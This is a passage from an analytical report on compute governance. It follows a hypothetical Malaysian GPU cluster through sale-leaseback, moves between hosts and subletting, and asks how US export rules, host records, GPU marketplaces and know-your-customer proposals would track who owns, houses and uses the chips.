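R rents computing time, so it would have no right to collect a server. But N might have sublet part of its cage to another company, which could ask to collect its own machines. Subletting at Equinix requires Equinix's written consent, and N would remain responsible for the space. If someone from the subtenant came to a QTS building and wasn't on the access list, security would tell them to contact their company's representative, and would turn them away if nobody with authority approved the visit. In practice, the subtenant's request would have to go through N.

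Expedient applies the same principle to clients whose equipment is in buildings that other companies run. These clients must arrange every shipment through Expedient instead of dealing with the building's operator. The operator's log may then show only Expedient's name, so an inspector would have to ask both companies to find out whose server had left.

**If the tenant stops paying.** An optional clause in Equinix's contract lets the company stop a customer from removing equipment until the customer pays. When a contract ends, the customer normally has ten days to collect its equipment or give instructions. After that, Equinix can treat the equipment as abandoned and sell it. The definition of customer equipment includes machines that the customer controls but does not own, so if N collapsed and F reacted slowly, a host with these terms might try to sell F's chips. F could dispute this in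 court, but by then the host might have sold the servers and the buyer might have moved them to another building.

### What lawyers tell hosts to ask

Hosts that only house other companies' GPU servers may no longer be right to assume that US export controls hardly concern them, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, written before the November 2026 rule. The firm advises hosts to find out which GPUs are in their buildings, who owns and accesses them, and what they are for. It also advises them to ask for the chips' export classification and the licence, or licence exception, under which they arrived, and suggests reviewing the information that the US exporter filed with the government.

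The contract should then give the host ways to act on what it learns. Greenberg Traurig recommends warranties that the tenant complies with US law, rights to audit the tenant, and a right to terminate if the tenant breaks its promises. Tenants should renew their certifications periodically, and the host should check them against the tenants' public statements.

This would be hard for H. It can ask N for the export licence, but a distributor may have imported the chips and kept the paperwork. An audit right against N wouldn't let H examine R's customer list either, unless N had obtained the same right from R.

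Signed promises also have limited value. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warns against relying on standard clauses when other facts point to a violation. In June, the firm judged in *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) that US authorities were unlikely to accept certifications as sufficient in such cases. BIS's list of warning signs includes a cloud company that can't or won't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. N can't honestly confirm this unless R tells it who R's customers are, so a careful host might find this warning sign at a lawful neocloud.

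BIS also recommends extra scrutiny of data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. N's cluster is far below that, but H's whole building might not be.

### Whether a passive host can be liable

Greenberg Traurig warns that even non-US operators may face liability if restricted GPUs or sanctioned users are present in their buildings, including through tenants and subtenants. Read literally, this would make a host liable even for chips or users it had no way to discover. The rules the firm describes are narrower, and place the duty to obtain a licence on the exporter, or on the company that re-exports the chips from a third country. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule likewise requires exporters, re-exporters and those who transfer chips within a country to obtain a licence.

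The greater danger for a host is General Prohibition 10 of the EAR. According to Morgan Lewis, it forbids storing, using or servicing goods, among many other activities, when a person knows that a violation involving them has occurred or is about to occur. A host stores servers and keeps them running, so the prohibition could easily apply to it.

Whether H breaks this prohibition then depends on what it knew, and knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. The EAR allow BIS to infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts, so H can't protect itself by refusing to look at suspicious paperwork. But if N appeared legitimate and nothing suggested otherwise, H would not break the prohibition merely because an earlier violation involving the chips later came to light.

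There is little evidence of how BIS would treat a passive host. Morgan Lewis cites a $140 million penalty from July 2025 that relied on the "high probability" standard, but an exporter paid it. Greenberg Traurig names no case against a host that only rented out space. Nichols, Kotlarsky and Blumberg (2026) write in *How Data Center Accounting May Draw Enforcement Scrutiny* that enforcement actions involving data centers have started to emerge, though these could include actions against companies that buy and run their own chips. The rules expose a host to liability that it would be unwise to ignore, but that liability remains largely untested.

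Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reports that BIS has warned it may add foreign companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for acting against US interests, even if they have not violated the EAR. If a host were listed, suppliers would need a licence to send it US-controlled equipment, which could cost it more than a fine. BIS's example was training AI models that could support weapons or military intelligence, so the chips' operator or user seems a more likely target than the host.

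The EAR don't generally require someone who learns of a violation to tell BIS, though they may. Under General Prohibition 10, a host that learns its tenant's chips arrived illegally must stop dealing with them. Stopping is awkward because the prohibition also covers removing, transporting and disposing of the chips, so the host would probably need BIS's permission to send them back. If the chips are lawful, the host has no violation to disclose. H could watch all 128 servers leave and comply fully with these rules without telling any government.

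### The case for and against making the host the custodian

If a register named H as custodian of record, H could fairly object that it doesn't own the chips and can't tell what they do. It may also have refused responsibility for them in its contracts. QTS denies being a bailee (someone who takes charge of another person's goods and must look after them) and forbids customers to name it as the recipient of a shipment. Equinix limits its liability for a technician's job to the fee for that job. A host would not willingly accept a large penalty for miscounting servers if it charges only a small fee to count them.

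Confidentiality is a weaker objection. Equinix's contract restricts disclosure of a customer's non-public information, except where a law, regulation or government order requires it. A host with similar terms might be unable to give its removal log to a register voluntarily, but free to do so if the law required it.

The case for involving the host is that it may be the only company other than the tenant, N, that can see a server leave. F may be in another country, and the lender's examiner may visit only once a year. N knows about every move, but a register would be checking N's own account. The case is much weaker when N leases the whole building and runs the dock itself.

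Hosts can report equipment movements when a government builds the system for it. Equinix's *Colombia IBX Data Center Customer Procedure* covers a data center in Bogotá's free trade zone, where customs rules apply to everything that enters or leaves. The customer supplies an inventory with serial numbers, and the host's staff verify the equipment and enter its arrival in the zone's inventory software. The zone must approve before a server can leave, as must the customs authority if the server is going abroad. The host's staff then check the equipment at the exit. For foreign goods, the shipping papers name the host's local company alongside the customer.

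The Bogotá system exists to collect duties, and the customer still gathers most of the documents. But the system requires no knowledge of workloads or of the customer's own customers, which suggests that a host could record chip arrivals and departures without accepting responsibility for how the chips are used.

### Event 2: N moves the chips to another host

In this event all 1,024 chips move from H's building to a second host's, which changes only their physical custody. F still owns them, N still runs them, and R's customers can return once the servers are back on.

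If N rents a cage and both hosts check serial numbers, H should have a list of the 128 servers that left, and the second host should have a list of those that arrived. An official with both lists would notice if only 120 had arrived. Neither host could notice this alone, because H knows the destination only from N's paperwork and the second host may not know how many servers left.

The evidence is much weaker if H records only 32 loaded cabinets, because a cabinet could leave with three servers instead of four. If N had leased the whole building, H might have no removal record at all. It might see power use fall by about 1.3 megawatts, but the same would happen if N switched the cluster off for maintenance.

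With a day's notice, H can prepare its log, but an official who received a copy would have little time to object before the truck left. Under a system like Bogotá's, the servers would stay in the building until the authorities approved the move.

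## Renting out rented chips: neoclouds, resellers and GPU marketplaces

N can rent the 128 servers to one customer after another, and those customers can rent them out again, all without the servers leaving H's building. How much control a customer gets depends on what N sells, which can range from the whole cluster for five years to one chip for the two seconds a model needs to answer a question.

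### What a customer gets

| What the customer rents | What the customer controls | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A whole cluster | What all the servers run, and often who else may use them | Repairs, power and the servers' location |
| A bare-metal server | The operating system and everything that runs on it | The power to switch off, wipe or replace the server |
| A virtual machine | An operating system of its own, inside the provider's server | The software that assigns chips to customers |
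| A container (a packaged program with its files) | The program | The operating system |
| A model served over the internet | The questions it sends | Everything else, including which chip answers |

A bare-metal customer gets the most control over a single machine. The provider can still cut the power or reinstall the software through a small management computer inside the server, but it normally can't see which programs the customer runs. A reseller has good reason to prefer bare metal because it can divide the server among its own customers.

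A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer. The provider runs a program called a hypervisor, which can assign one or more GPUs to each virtual machine. If the provider stops a virtual machine and restarts it on another server, the customer gets different chips and may not notice. A customer that rents eight H100s for a month may therefore not use the same eight throughout.

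Customers who rent bare-metal servers can sometimes identify a chip better than the host can. Nvidia's software can report each GPU's serial number, so if R rented whole servers from N, R could list every chip in them within minutes.

When customers use a model over the internet, almost nothing links them to a particular chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the big cloud companies sell this kind of access to models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A server typically processes requests from many customers together, and a large model may be spread over several chips. One chip can therefore serve hundreds of people in a minute, and none of them could identify it.

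A contract's name is a poor guide to the arrangement, since a "cloud service" can be anything from a whole cluster to a single virtual machine. Whoever keeps a chip register would need to ask what the customer can do with the servers.

### Neoclouds that supply larger clouds

Some of the biggest customers of neoclouds are other cloud companies. In August 2026 Lambda raised about $1 billion of private debt to buy Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease, according to TNW's *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Lambda had already announced a multibillion-dollar agreement to supply Microsoft with infrastructure using tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs.

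Outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft will rent these chips to its own customers, as it does with some neocloud capacity, or keep them for its own AI work. If it rents them out, the chain runs from the lenders to Lambda, then to Microsoft and its customer, who may sell a service to the public. Lambda would know Microsoft was using its servers but might never learn who Microsoft's customers were.

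An AI developer can rent chips from a neocloud directly or through another cloud company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI gets computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud. CoreWeave knows that OpenAI is the customer when OpenAI rents from it directly, but if OpenAI used a neocloud's chips through Microsoft, the neocloud's records might list only Microsoft.

Financing announcements give little more detail. In August, Lambda (2026) announced a $926 million loan, made through an SPV, to equip one "investment-grade offtaker", meaning a customer with a strong credit rating that has agreed in advance to buy the capacity. The announcement's headline doesn't name the customer. This is probably the $917 million loan that TNW links to Lambda's contract with Nvidia, since lenders often pay out slightly less than a loan's face value, and a 1% discount on $926 million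 would leave about $917 million.

A third announcement is harder to match. On 1 October Lambda closed a $1.008 billion loan for three deployments serving two investment-grade customers, according to Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026). This could be the final form of the debt that Bloomberg described in August, with Microsoft as one of the two customers, or a separate loan. It is a delayed-draw loan, so Lambda takes the money in stages and the closing date is a poor guide to when the chips will arrive.

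Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, has a five-year contract with Microsoft worth $19.4 billion. According to TNW, Nebius says it holds around $40 billion of contracts that it could securitise, meaning it could sell investors claims on the payments the contracts will bring in. Investors could trade those claims without changing who owned, housed or used the chips, so a chip register could ignore the trades.

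Neoclouds seek customers like Microsoft in large part because of what lenders require. According to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), lenders want a long contract with a financially strong customer, or a guarantee from one, before they will finance a neocloud's chips. The most common contract lasts five years. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the analysis, sells advice to GPU lenders and gains if they make riskier deals, but its account fits the Lambda and Nebius deals. On paper, a chip under a five-year contract has one customer for the whole term, but the people who use it through Microsoft could change every hour.

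### Guarantors: Nvidia and Google

Smaller customers often can't offer lenders that security. AI startups may have plenty of cash but no credit rating, and companies that run models for others are unwilling to sign for more than a year, according to Nishball and colleagues. In July 2026 Nvidia introduced a programme meant to help neoclouds serve them. It works like this:

1. A neocloud buys Nvidia systems, mostly with borrowed money.
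2. Nvidia promises to rent capacity at agreed prices, typically for six years, if the neocloud can't find enough other customers. This promise is known as a backstop.
3. Lenders base the size of their loan on the income that Nvidia has promised.
4. The neocloud rents the chips to whoever will pay more.
5. Nvidia takes a share of any income above the guaranteed level.

Nishball and colleagues give an example with the GB300, a newer chip than the H100. The neocloud charges customers $6.75 an hour in the first year, and Nvidia guarantees a price of $3.68. If Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, it gets $1.23 and the neocloud keeps $5.52. If nobody else wanted the chips, the neocloud would rent them to Nvidia and roughly break even or take a small loss, but it could still repay its lenders. In *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, Gerut (2026) quotes Colette Kress, then Nvidia's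 chief financial officer, as saying "we get paid twice".

By 26 July Nvidia had committed $36 billion to these agreements, according to its *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). Its obligation shrinks as other customers take up the capacity, or as Nvidia uses it for its own research. The neocloud can also stop supplying Nvidia and sell the capacity to a customer who pays more. Nvidia could therefore start using some chips, stop, and later start again under the same contract.

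It is less clear whether Nvidia has a say in who else may use the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* describes a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia told some neoclouds to rent only to customers it had approved. The Journal also reported that Nvidia had paused some deals, partly because partners were irritated and partly because it was worried about competition law. Nvidia denied the pause and said the programme was still in place. Nishball and colleagues had written in July that neoclouds were free to rent to any customer.

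Both accounts could be true if terms differ between contracts, and Nishball and colleagues expect each neocloud to negotiate its own. A guarantor that can reject a customer has some of the operational control that a custody record would otherwise attribute to the neocloud, while one that only promises to pay has no control over the chips. In November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia would take "a very strong look" at the customers it helps with financing, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026). The remark seems to concern which neoclouds get support, not who rents from them.

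Nvidia provides financial support for data centers as well as chips. It has guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data-center rent, and the neoclouds have set aside $712 million that would cover part of any loss. It has also signed about $20 billion of leases, each lasting roughly fifteen years, which it expects to reassign to other companies. If one of those leases began before Nvidia had reassigned it, the host's records would list Nvidia as the tenant of a building meant for another company's servers.

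A much larger guarantee, capped at $105 billion, covers part of the rent and power payments for an Ohio campus that an OpenAI affiliate will lease. Nvidia says that in return the site will house only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. A guarantor can thus decide whose chips go into a building without owning the building or running anything in it.

Google has made similar arrangements with Fluidstack, a neocloud. Clifford Chance says that Google backstops Fluidstack's lease payments, and that such deals may encourage neoclouds to use Google's own chips or services. At a New York State site owned by the data-center company TeraWulf, Google had agreed by August 2025 to back about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. The guarantee covers rent for the building, so it doesn't by itself give Google title to the chips inside. An official who knew only that Google guaranteed the lease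 might easily assume that Google ran the site.

Until someone calls on a guarantee, a register has little reason to list the guarantor, unless the guarantor can also reject customers.

### How a GPU marketplace works

Neoclouds sign their largest customers through months of negotiation. A GPU marketplace is a website that lets a stranger rent one chip within minutes, often from a company or individual that the stranger knows only by a machine number. Vast.ai, one of the larger marketplaces, handled a typical rental in 2025 roughly as follows:

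1. The supplier opened an account, accepted a hosting agreement and installed Vast.ai's software on its machine.
2. The software read the GPU model and memory from the machine and measured its speed and internet connection.
3. The supplier set an hourly price, the smallest number of GPUs it would rent together and the date when the offer would end.
4. Vast.ai listed the machine with its approximate location and a reliability score, and marked it as verified if it had passed further tests.
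5. A renter filtered the list, picked a machine and chose the software to load.
6. The machine started a container, and the renter logged in over the internet.
7. Vast.ai deducted the cost from the renter's prepaid credit by the second and later paid the supplier, minus a commission.

Other marketplaces divide this work differently. RunPod sells capacity from its chosen partner data centers and has also offered cheaper machines from individual suppliers. Akash is decentralized, so no single company signs the contracts. Suppliers and renters find each other through a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The table shows how the three marketplaces worked in 2025.

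| | Vast.ai | RunPod | Akash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the machines | Individuals and data centers | Partner data centers, plus some individuals | Anyone who ran the network's software |
| How renters found a machine | They picked an offer, or bid for cheaper time that a higher bidder could take over | They picked a GPU type and usually a region, and RunPod assigned a machine | They published an order, suppliers bid, and they chose a bid |
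| How they paid | Prepaid credit | Prepaid credit | A deposit that the network released as the rental ran |
| What identified a renter | An account and a payment method | An account and a payment method | A cryptocurrency wallet could be enough |
| Who checked the supplier's description | Vast.ai's tests | RunPod's selection of suppliers | Independent auditors, if the supplier had asked for an audit |

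An email address and a payment card identify a renter well enough to collect payment. They are much weaker evidence of who is doing the work, since the card may belong to a contractor or a reseller with customers of its own. If the renter pays from a cryptocurrency wallet, the marketplace may not even have a name. The supplier usually learns less than the marketplace, because it sees only a container running on its machine and money arriving in its account.

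Suppliers have to give somewhat more information because the marketplace has to pay them. Vast.ai also asked data-center operators for extra documents if they wanted a special label on their listings. But a marketplace mainly wants to know whether the machine works and has little commercial reason to ask for proof of title, so R could probably list servers that it rents from N, which leases them from F. A customer renting them from R would reasonably assume that R owned them.

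The model name that a rented machine reports is easy to fake, because it is just text passed on by the supplier's own software. A speed test is better evidence, because a supplier can't make an old gaming card labelled as an H100 calculate as fast as a real one. Even a good test shows only that a fast chip was available during the test. It doesn't establish the chip's serial number or rule out that the supplier has listed the same chip on two marketplaces.

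**Checking the location.** Marketplaces commonly estimate a machine's location from its internet address, but a supplier can disguise this by routing traffic through another country. Response time is stronger evidence, because signals in optical fibre travel only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a machine answers a trusted server with a round trip of two milliseconds, it can't be more than about 200 kilometres from that server. That could confirm that a chip was near Kuala Lumpur, but not which building it was in.

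io.net shows what can happen when a marketplace depends on suppliers' own declarations. The network paid suppliers in its own cryptocurrency token, which gave people a reason to register GPUs that didn't exist. In April 2024 it acknowledged that it had a problem with fake GPUs, and that an attacker had altered the descriptions of machines on its site. It then introduced stricter technical checks. A government register would pay no rewards, but companies could have other reasons to misstate what they hold, such as hiding that some chips have gone.

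### Why an hourly rental can't be a custody transfer

If N rented out all 1,024 chips individually on a marketplace, and each chip went to a new customer every hour, there would be 24,576 rentals a day, or about nine million a year. An H100 can also be divided into as many as seven parts, each with its own user. If N divided every chip into seven, the daily total would rise to about 172,000. A register that recorded both the start and end of each rental would need two entries per rental.

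N would be unlikely to run its cluster that way. More realistically, R might rent 256 of the chips and sublet them individually for six hours at a time, with customers for three quarters of the available hours. R would still start 768 rentals a day, or about 280,000 a year. Moving the whole cluster to another host would require 1,024 register changes, and N might do that once in five years.

Naming hourly renters as holders would make the register less useful. Someone who rents a chip for an hour can't unplug it, ship it abroad or say where it is. An inspector looking for a missing chip would have to contact a student who once used it to generate pictures, and the current entry would no longer name N and H, which could help. The number of entries is a smaller problem, since banks process far more payments than this.

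It makes more sense to keep two kinds of record. The custody record stays the same until someone reports a change. The usage log lists each session on the chip, with the customer's account and the start and end times. Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing. An investigator could start with a serial number in the register, ask N which customer had that server on a certain night, and then ask R the same question.

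This works only if each company's records can be matched to the next company's. N's log might show that R had server 41 on 3 March, while R's log shows only that a customer rented "one H100" that day. R would need to record which physical chip it had assigned. The two companies would also have to keep their logs for a similar period, because N's records can't identify R's customer once R has deleted its own.

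A government might want large rentals to be reported without having to ask. A threshold based on chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours rented, would identify these rentals better than one based on duration alone. A customer that rents one chip for a year uses 8,760 chip-hours, while a customer that rents the whole cluster for two weeks uses about 344,000 and could train a far more capable model. If the rule covered any rental longer than, say, a month, only the first customer's rental would have to be reported. R might still split a large order among several accounts to stay below a chip-hour threshold. To catch this, N or R would have to know which accounts belong to the same customer.

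### Making cloud companies identify their customers

Banks have to check who their customers are, and several proposals would extend a similar duty to cloud companies. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for companies that rent out enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI models. The scheme would focus on the largest customers, so someone renting one GPU for an afternoon would not have to prove their identity.

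In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule for US companies that rent out computing infrastructure on which customers can run software they choose. It would have covered bare-metal servers and virtual machines, but generally not a model served over the internet, because the provider has already chosen the software.

Under the proposal, a provider would have to find out whether each customer was foreign and verify the identity of those that were. It would collect the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to log in. For a company, the provider would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The provider would keep these records for two years after the account closed.

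The department paid particular attention to foreign resellers, because a provider can identify a reseller and still know nothing about the people who use its servers. The US provider would have to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification programme. If the department asked for a copy of a reseller's written programme, the provider would have ten days to supply it. If a reseller failed to comply and didn't fix the problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

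This would make the provider answerable for its reseller's procedures without necessarily giving it the reseller's customer list. The compromise is commercially sensible, because a reseller that handed over the list would be telling its supplier whom to approach directly. But the provider would have trouble detecting a reseller that had excellent written procedures and didn't follow them. A second reseller further down the chain would make detection even harder.

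The proposal also did not require providers to record chip serial numbers alongside the people, accounts and internet addresses it would have linked. It was meant to stop foreign hackers from using American servers anonymously, and it hardly matters for that purpose which server they use. An export-control officer who started with a particular chip would still need the provider's usage log.

A separate part of the rule would have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. That part was based on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not affect the identification duties, which were based on an order from January 2021. The department had not issued a final rule by mid-2025, and BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access relies on export licences instead.

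### Event 3: N rents a further block to R

Suppose the block is 256 chips in 32 servers, and R rents it for a year. F still owns the servers, and H still houses them and probably doesn't notice the deal. F may have to approve the deal if the lease restricts subletting, but the approval would probably cover R and not R's customers.

If N gives R the 32 servers as bare metal, R decides what they run for the whole year. N can state which servers R has, and R can read the serial numbers of the GPUs. A register could then list R as the operator of those chips, with start and end dates, while N remained the company that could have them moved. If N replaced a broken server with one from another part of the cluster, it would have to report the change.

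N might instead sell R the right to use any 256 chips at a time. R's customers could be on one set of servers in the morning and another in the afternoon. N could report how much capacity R had bought, but an entry linking R to particular serial numbers would soon be wrong. The deal therefore belongs in N's usage log, even though R pays for the same number of chips over the same year.

Under either version, N can't identify R's customers without R's help. The January 2024 proposal would have obliged N to check R's identification programme only if N were a US company and R a foreign one. If N were Malaysian, the proposal wouldn't have applied to it, even though the chips were American. N could still write a similar duty into its contract with R. Clifford Chance advises companies to consider how far they should pass obligations in their supply contracts on to their customers. F could use this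 approach to require N to obtain certain information from R.

The best time for N to ask for records is before R gets access. N could require R to record which physical chip each session used, keep those logs for a fixed period and produce them when an authority lawfully requests them. R might reasonably refuse to give N its customers' names, but it could agree to give them to an independent auditor. Once R's customers are using the servers, N can still cut R off for refusing, but N would lose a year of rent and might never find out who had used its chips.

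## Which changes US export rules treat as a transfer

For a chip that stays in Malaysia, US export rules depend on the chip's use. N can therefore probably sell all 1,024 chips to F and lease them back without an export licence, since only the owner changes. When that lease ends, F may need a licence to lease the chips to someone else, because that would change who uses them.

### Export, reexport and transfer

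The EAR can apply to a chip that has never been in the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in America, but foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC make them. Morgan Lewis explains that under the foreign direct product rules, goods made abroad with US technology can fall under the EAR. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Being Malaysian doesn't exempt N either. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) notes that the EAR control transfers by foreign persons as well as US ones.

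Three kinds of event can require a licence:

- An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, according to BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2025). The term also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country.
- A *reexport* is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
- A *transfer (in-country)* happens when an item stays in one foreign country but its end use or end user changes, according to BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*.

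For chips, none of these definitions mentions title. BIS does count ownership for certain spacecraft, so a person in the United States who transfers "registration, control, or ownership" of one to a foreigner has made an export, even if nothing moves. This makes sense because a rule based on shipment would not cover the sale of a satellite already in orbit. A leased server that stays in its rack poses a similar problem, but BIS has not written an equivalent rule for chips.

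The current definition of an in-country transfer dates from the 2016 rule. An older description remains in BIS's *Guidance on reexports* (2015), which refers to a shipment, transmission or release "from one person to another person". The two can give different answers if N moves its servers from H's building to another host's, because possession passes from one company to another but N is still running the servers for the same purpose. The regulation prevails over the guidance, but a compliance officer who found the guidance first could reasonably conclude that the move was a transfer.

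Whether a transfer needs a licence depends on the item, the country, who will use it and what for. An ordinary laptop can normally be transferred in Malaysia without a licence, but H100s no longer can, because the November rule requires one there. According to Morrison Foerster, the company making the transfer has to report it even when the exclusion for US-headquartered companies applies.

### Who counts as the end user

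BIS defines the parties to an export so that companies can fill in licence applications correctly. The definitions suit a machine that one company buys, receives and uses. They fit the Malaysian cluster less well, even if the exporter sold the chips directly to N.

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchaser | The person abroad who agrees to buy the item for delivery to the ultimate consignee | N |
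| Intermediate consignee | An agent who takes possession in order to deliver the item | A freight company, and perhaps H on the day the servers arrived |
| Ultimate consignee | The main party abroad who receives the item, excluding forwarding agents and other intermediaries | N |
| End user | The person abroad who receives the item and ultimately uses it | N, if running a cloud service counts as use |

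F is not in the table because it bought the chips after they had arrived. If F had bought them new and leased them to N, it might have been the purchaser. But the definition requires the purchaser to be a person abroad, so a Delaware company wouldn't fit. BIS adds that a purchaser is usually not a bank or an intermediary, and F resembles both.

The definition of an end user is the most important one here, because it determines when a transfer happens. It combines receiving an item with using it, which cloud computing separates. N received the chips, but R's customers use them without ever receiving one. If N is the end user, R can replace all its customers without causing a transfer, but if the customers are the end users, each new one could be a transfer, and R might gain hundreds a day.

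### The 2009 and 2014 opinions on renting out computing power

For many years BIS's interpretation favoured N. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, a written statement of how it interprets the rules, on cloud computing and on grid computing, which pools many machines over a network. The opinion concluded that providing computational capacity in these ways was not subject to the EAR, and BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That conclusion is consistent with the definition of an export, because the customer receives the results of a calculation and the hardware stays where it is.

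BIS took a similar view of software. A company could host a program on a US server and let people abroad use it without exporting it, as long as those users could not download the program and the company gave them no code, licence key or controlled technology.

A data center in Malaysia could therefore rent H100s to a company in China that would have needed a licence to import them, because the rental was not itself an export. Some rentals still carried legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that training AI models for Chinese customers could support weapons or military intelligence, uses that the EAR restrict separately. BIS also appears to view past rentals less favorably than the opinions suggest. The November rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data-center deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "significant but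 contestable".

Wiley concludes that the November rule narrows BIS's old position. Its new section 744.24 requires a licence when a data center provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, or to their subsidiaries. Below that level, and for other customers, BIS's earlier opinions still seem to be a good guide.

### Five events under the definitions

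The table applies these rules to all six events in the example except event 4, in which R signs a customer with a Chinese parent. Event 4 depends mainly on section 744.24.

| What changed | Is it a regulated transfer? | Who would have to act | Where the answer is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event 1.** N sells the chips to F and leases them back | No | Nobody needs a licence, but F should check how the chips reached Malaysia | Whether F becomes responsible for compliance because it has title |
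| **Event 2.** N moves the chips to another host | Not if they stay in Malaysia and N uses them as before; a move abroad is a reexport | N, if it sends them abroad | Whether BIS treats a new site as a transfer when it has approved a particular location |
| **Event 3.** N rents a further block to R | Normally no | N, if the rental would lead to computing power above the section 744.24 limit for Chinese companies | Whether R becomes the end user of servers it rents whole |
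| **Event 5.** N defaults and the lender steps in | No, if the lender only pays N's bills or takes over F; probably yes, if another company replaces N | F, or the lender acting through F's rights | Whether a temporary operator is a new end user |
| **Event 6.** F lets the chips to a new company | Yes, if the new company will run them | Probably F | Who must apply, and how the rules treat the time between leases |

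In Event 1, N runs the same chips for the same customers after the sale, so neither the end use nor the end user changes. It makes no difference whether F is in Malaysia, Delaware or Singapore, because only a shipment can be a reexport.

F still has reasons to look at the chips' history. The invoice for controlled goods normally carries a standard warning against reselling them to anyone other than the authorised recipient, unless the US government has approved the sale or US law otherwise allows it. US law should allow N's sale to F without such approval. But General Prohibition 10 forbids buying or financing chips that the buyer or lender knows were shipped illegally, just as it can make a host liable for knowingly storing them. Morgan Lewis warns that this can apply to companies that don't regard themselves as exporters, such as banks that make export loans secured on customers' unpaid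 invoices.

A Chinese-owned F would be a harder case. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the EAR's licence requirement still covers subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). (D:5 is the EAR's group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China.) On a literal reading, a Chinese-owned F could buy the chips without causing a transfer, as long as N kept using them. But F would gain the right to take them back at the end of the lease, so BIS might argue that the sale was the first step in an unlicensed transfer.

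**Event 2.** Trucking the chips across Kuala Lumpur is not a transfer if N remains the end user. Moving them to Singapore is a reexport, even if N keeps the same customers, and would normally need a licence. N's staff could easily overlook the difference because its lease and hosting contracts might treat both moves the same way.

The 2009 and 2014 opinions support treating the rental in event 3 as a service. That argument is weaker if R takes 32 whole servers for a year, installs its own operating system and decides who logs in. Such a rental looks much like an equipment lease, and if F leased the servers directly to R on the same terms, most people would call R the end user.

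The November rule gives some support to N's side. If renting a server made R an end user, N would seem to need a licence for even a small rental in Malaysia, unless R were a US-headquartered company. BIS would then have had little reason to set a threshold of 12 million TPP there. R's new block of 256 chips totals only about 4 million TPP. The threshold applies worldwide, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that BIS still distinguishes renting out computing power from handing over chips.

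**Event 5.** If N runs the cluster until the lender pays its overdue bills, the end user has not changed. If the lender brings in a replacement operator, the end user does change on the reading that favours N in ordinary rentals, even if every customer stays, because that reading treats the cloud operator as the end user. N's industry can't easily argue that only customers count as end users when an operator fails if it also argues that they don't count when a rental begins.

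This could hurt the lender, because H may cut off the power within days if nobody pays, while BIS could take much longer to decide on a licence. A US-headquartered replacement would avoid the wait if the company making the transfer met the reporting requirement. Lenders therefore have a reason to choose a replacement before anything goes wrong, and the chips may be worth less as collateral if few companies qualify.

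**Event 6.** Until 19 November 2026, F could in practice have leased the chips to an ordinary Malaysian company without a licence, because BIS never enforced the worldwide licence requirement introduced by the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. F would still have had to find out whether the company had a Chinese parent. F now needs a licence for an ordinary Malaysian company as well.

### What lawyers find unclear about leased chips

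Pinsent Masons asks who must comply, how the rules treat chips that are leased again, and how the parties should structure end-user certificates when the lessor keeps title.

The wording of the EAR is clearer about re-letting than the firm's caution suggests. A new lessee that takes over the servers and runs its own business on them is a new end user, even though F has owned them all along. The wording is less clear about a gap between leases, such as three months in which F leaves the servers switched off at H's building. The most natural reading is that one transfer occurs, when the new lessee takes over, but a cautious lawyer might ask BIS before N gives up the chips.

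It is harder to settle who is responsible, because more than one company can take part in a transfer. F signs the new lease, but N may hand the passwords to the new lessee, and H's technicians may reconnect the machines. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" among those who may need a licence when a data center starts serving Chinese companies. That wording lets BIS pursue whichever company acted, but it is less useful to F and N, who need to know in advance which of them should apply for a licence.

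An end-user certificate is a signed statement of who will use the goods and for what. F can certify that it owns the chips, but only N knows which customers it serves, and N's certificate stops being useful when its lease ends. A sensible lease would require each new lessee to sign its own certificate before getting access. Morgan Lewis similarly recommends that a data center leasing equipment to customers agree with them on who will give exporters the information and commitments needed for a licence.

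### How BIS's approval programmes handled split roles

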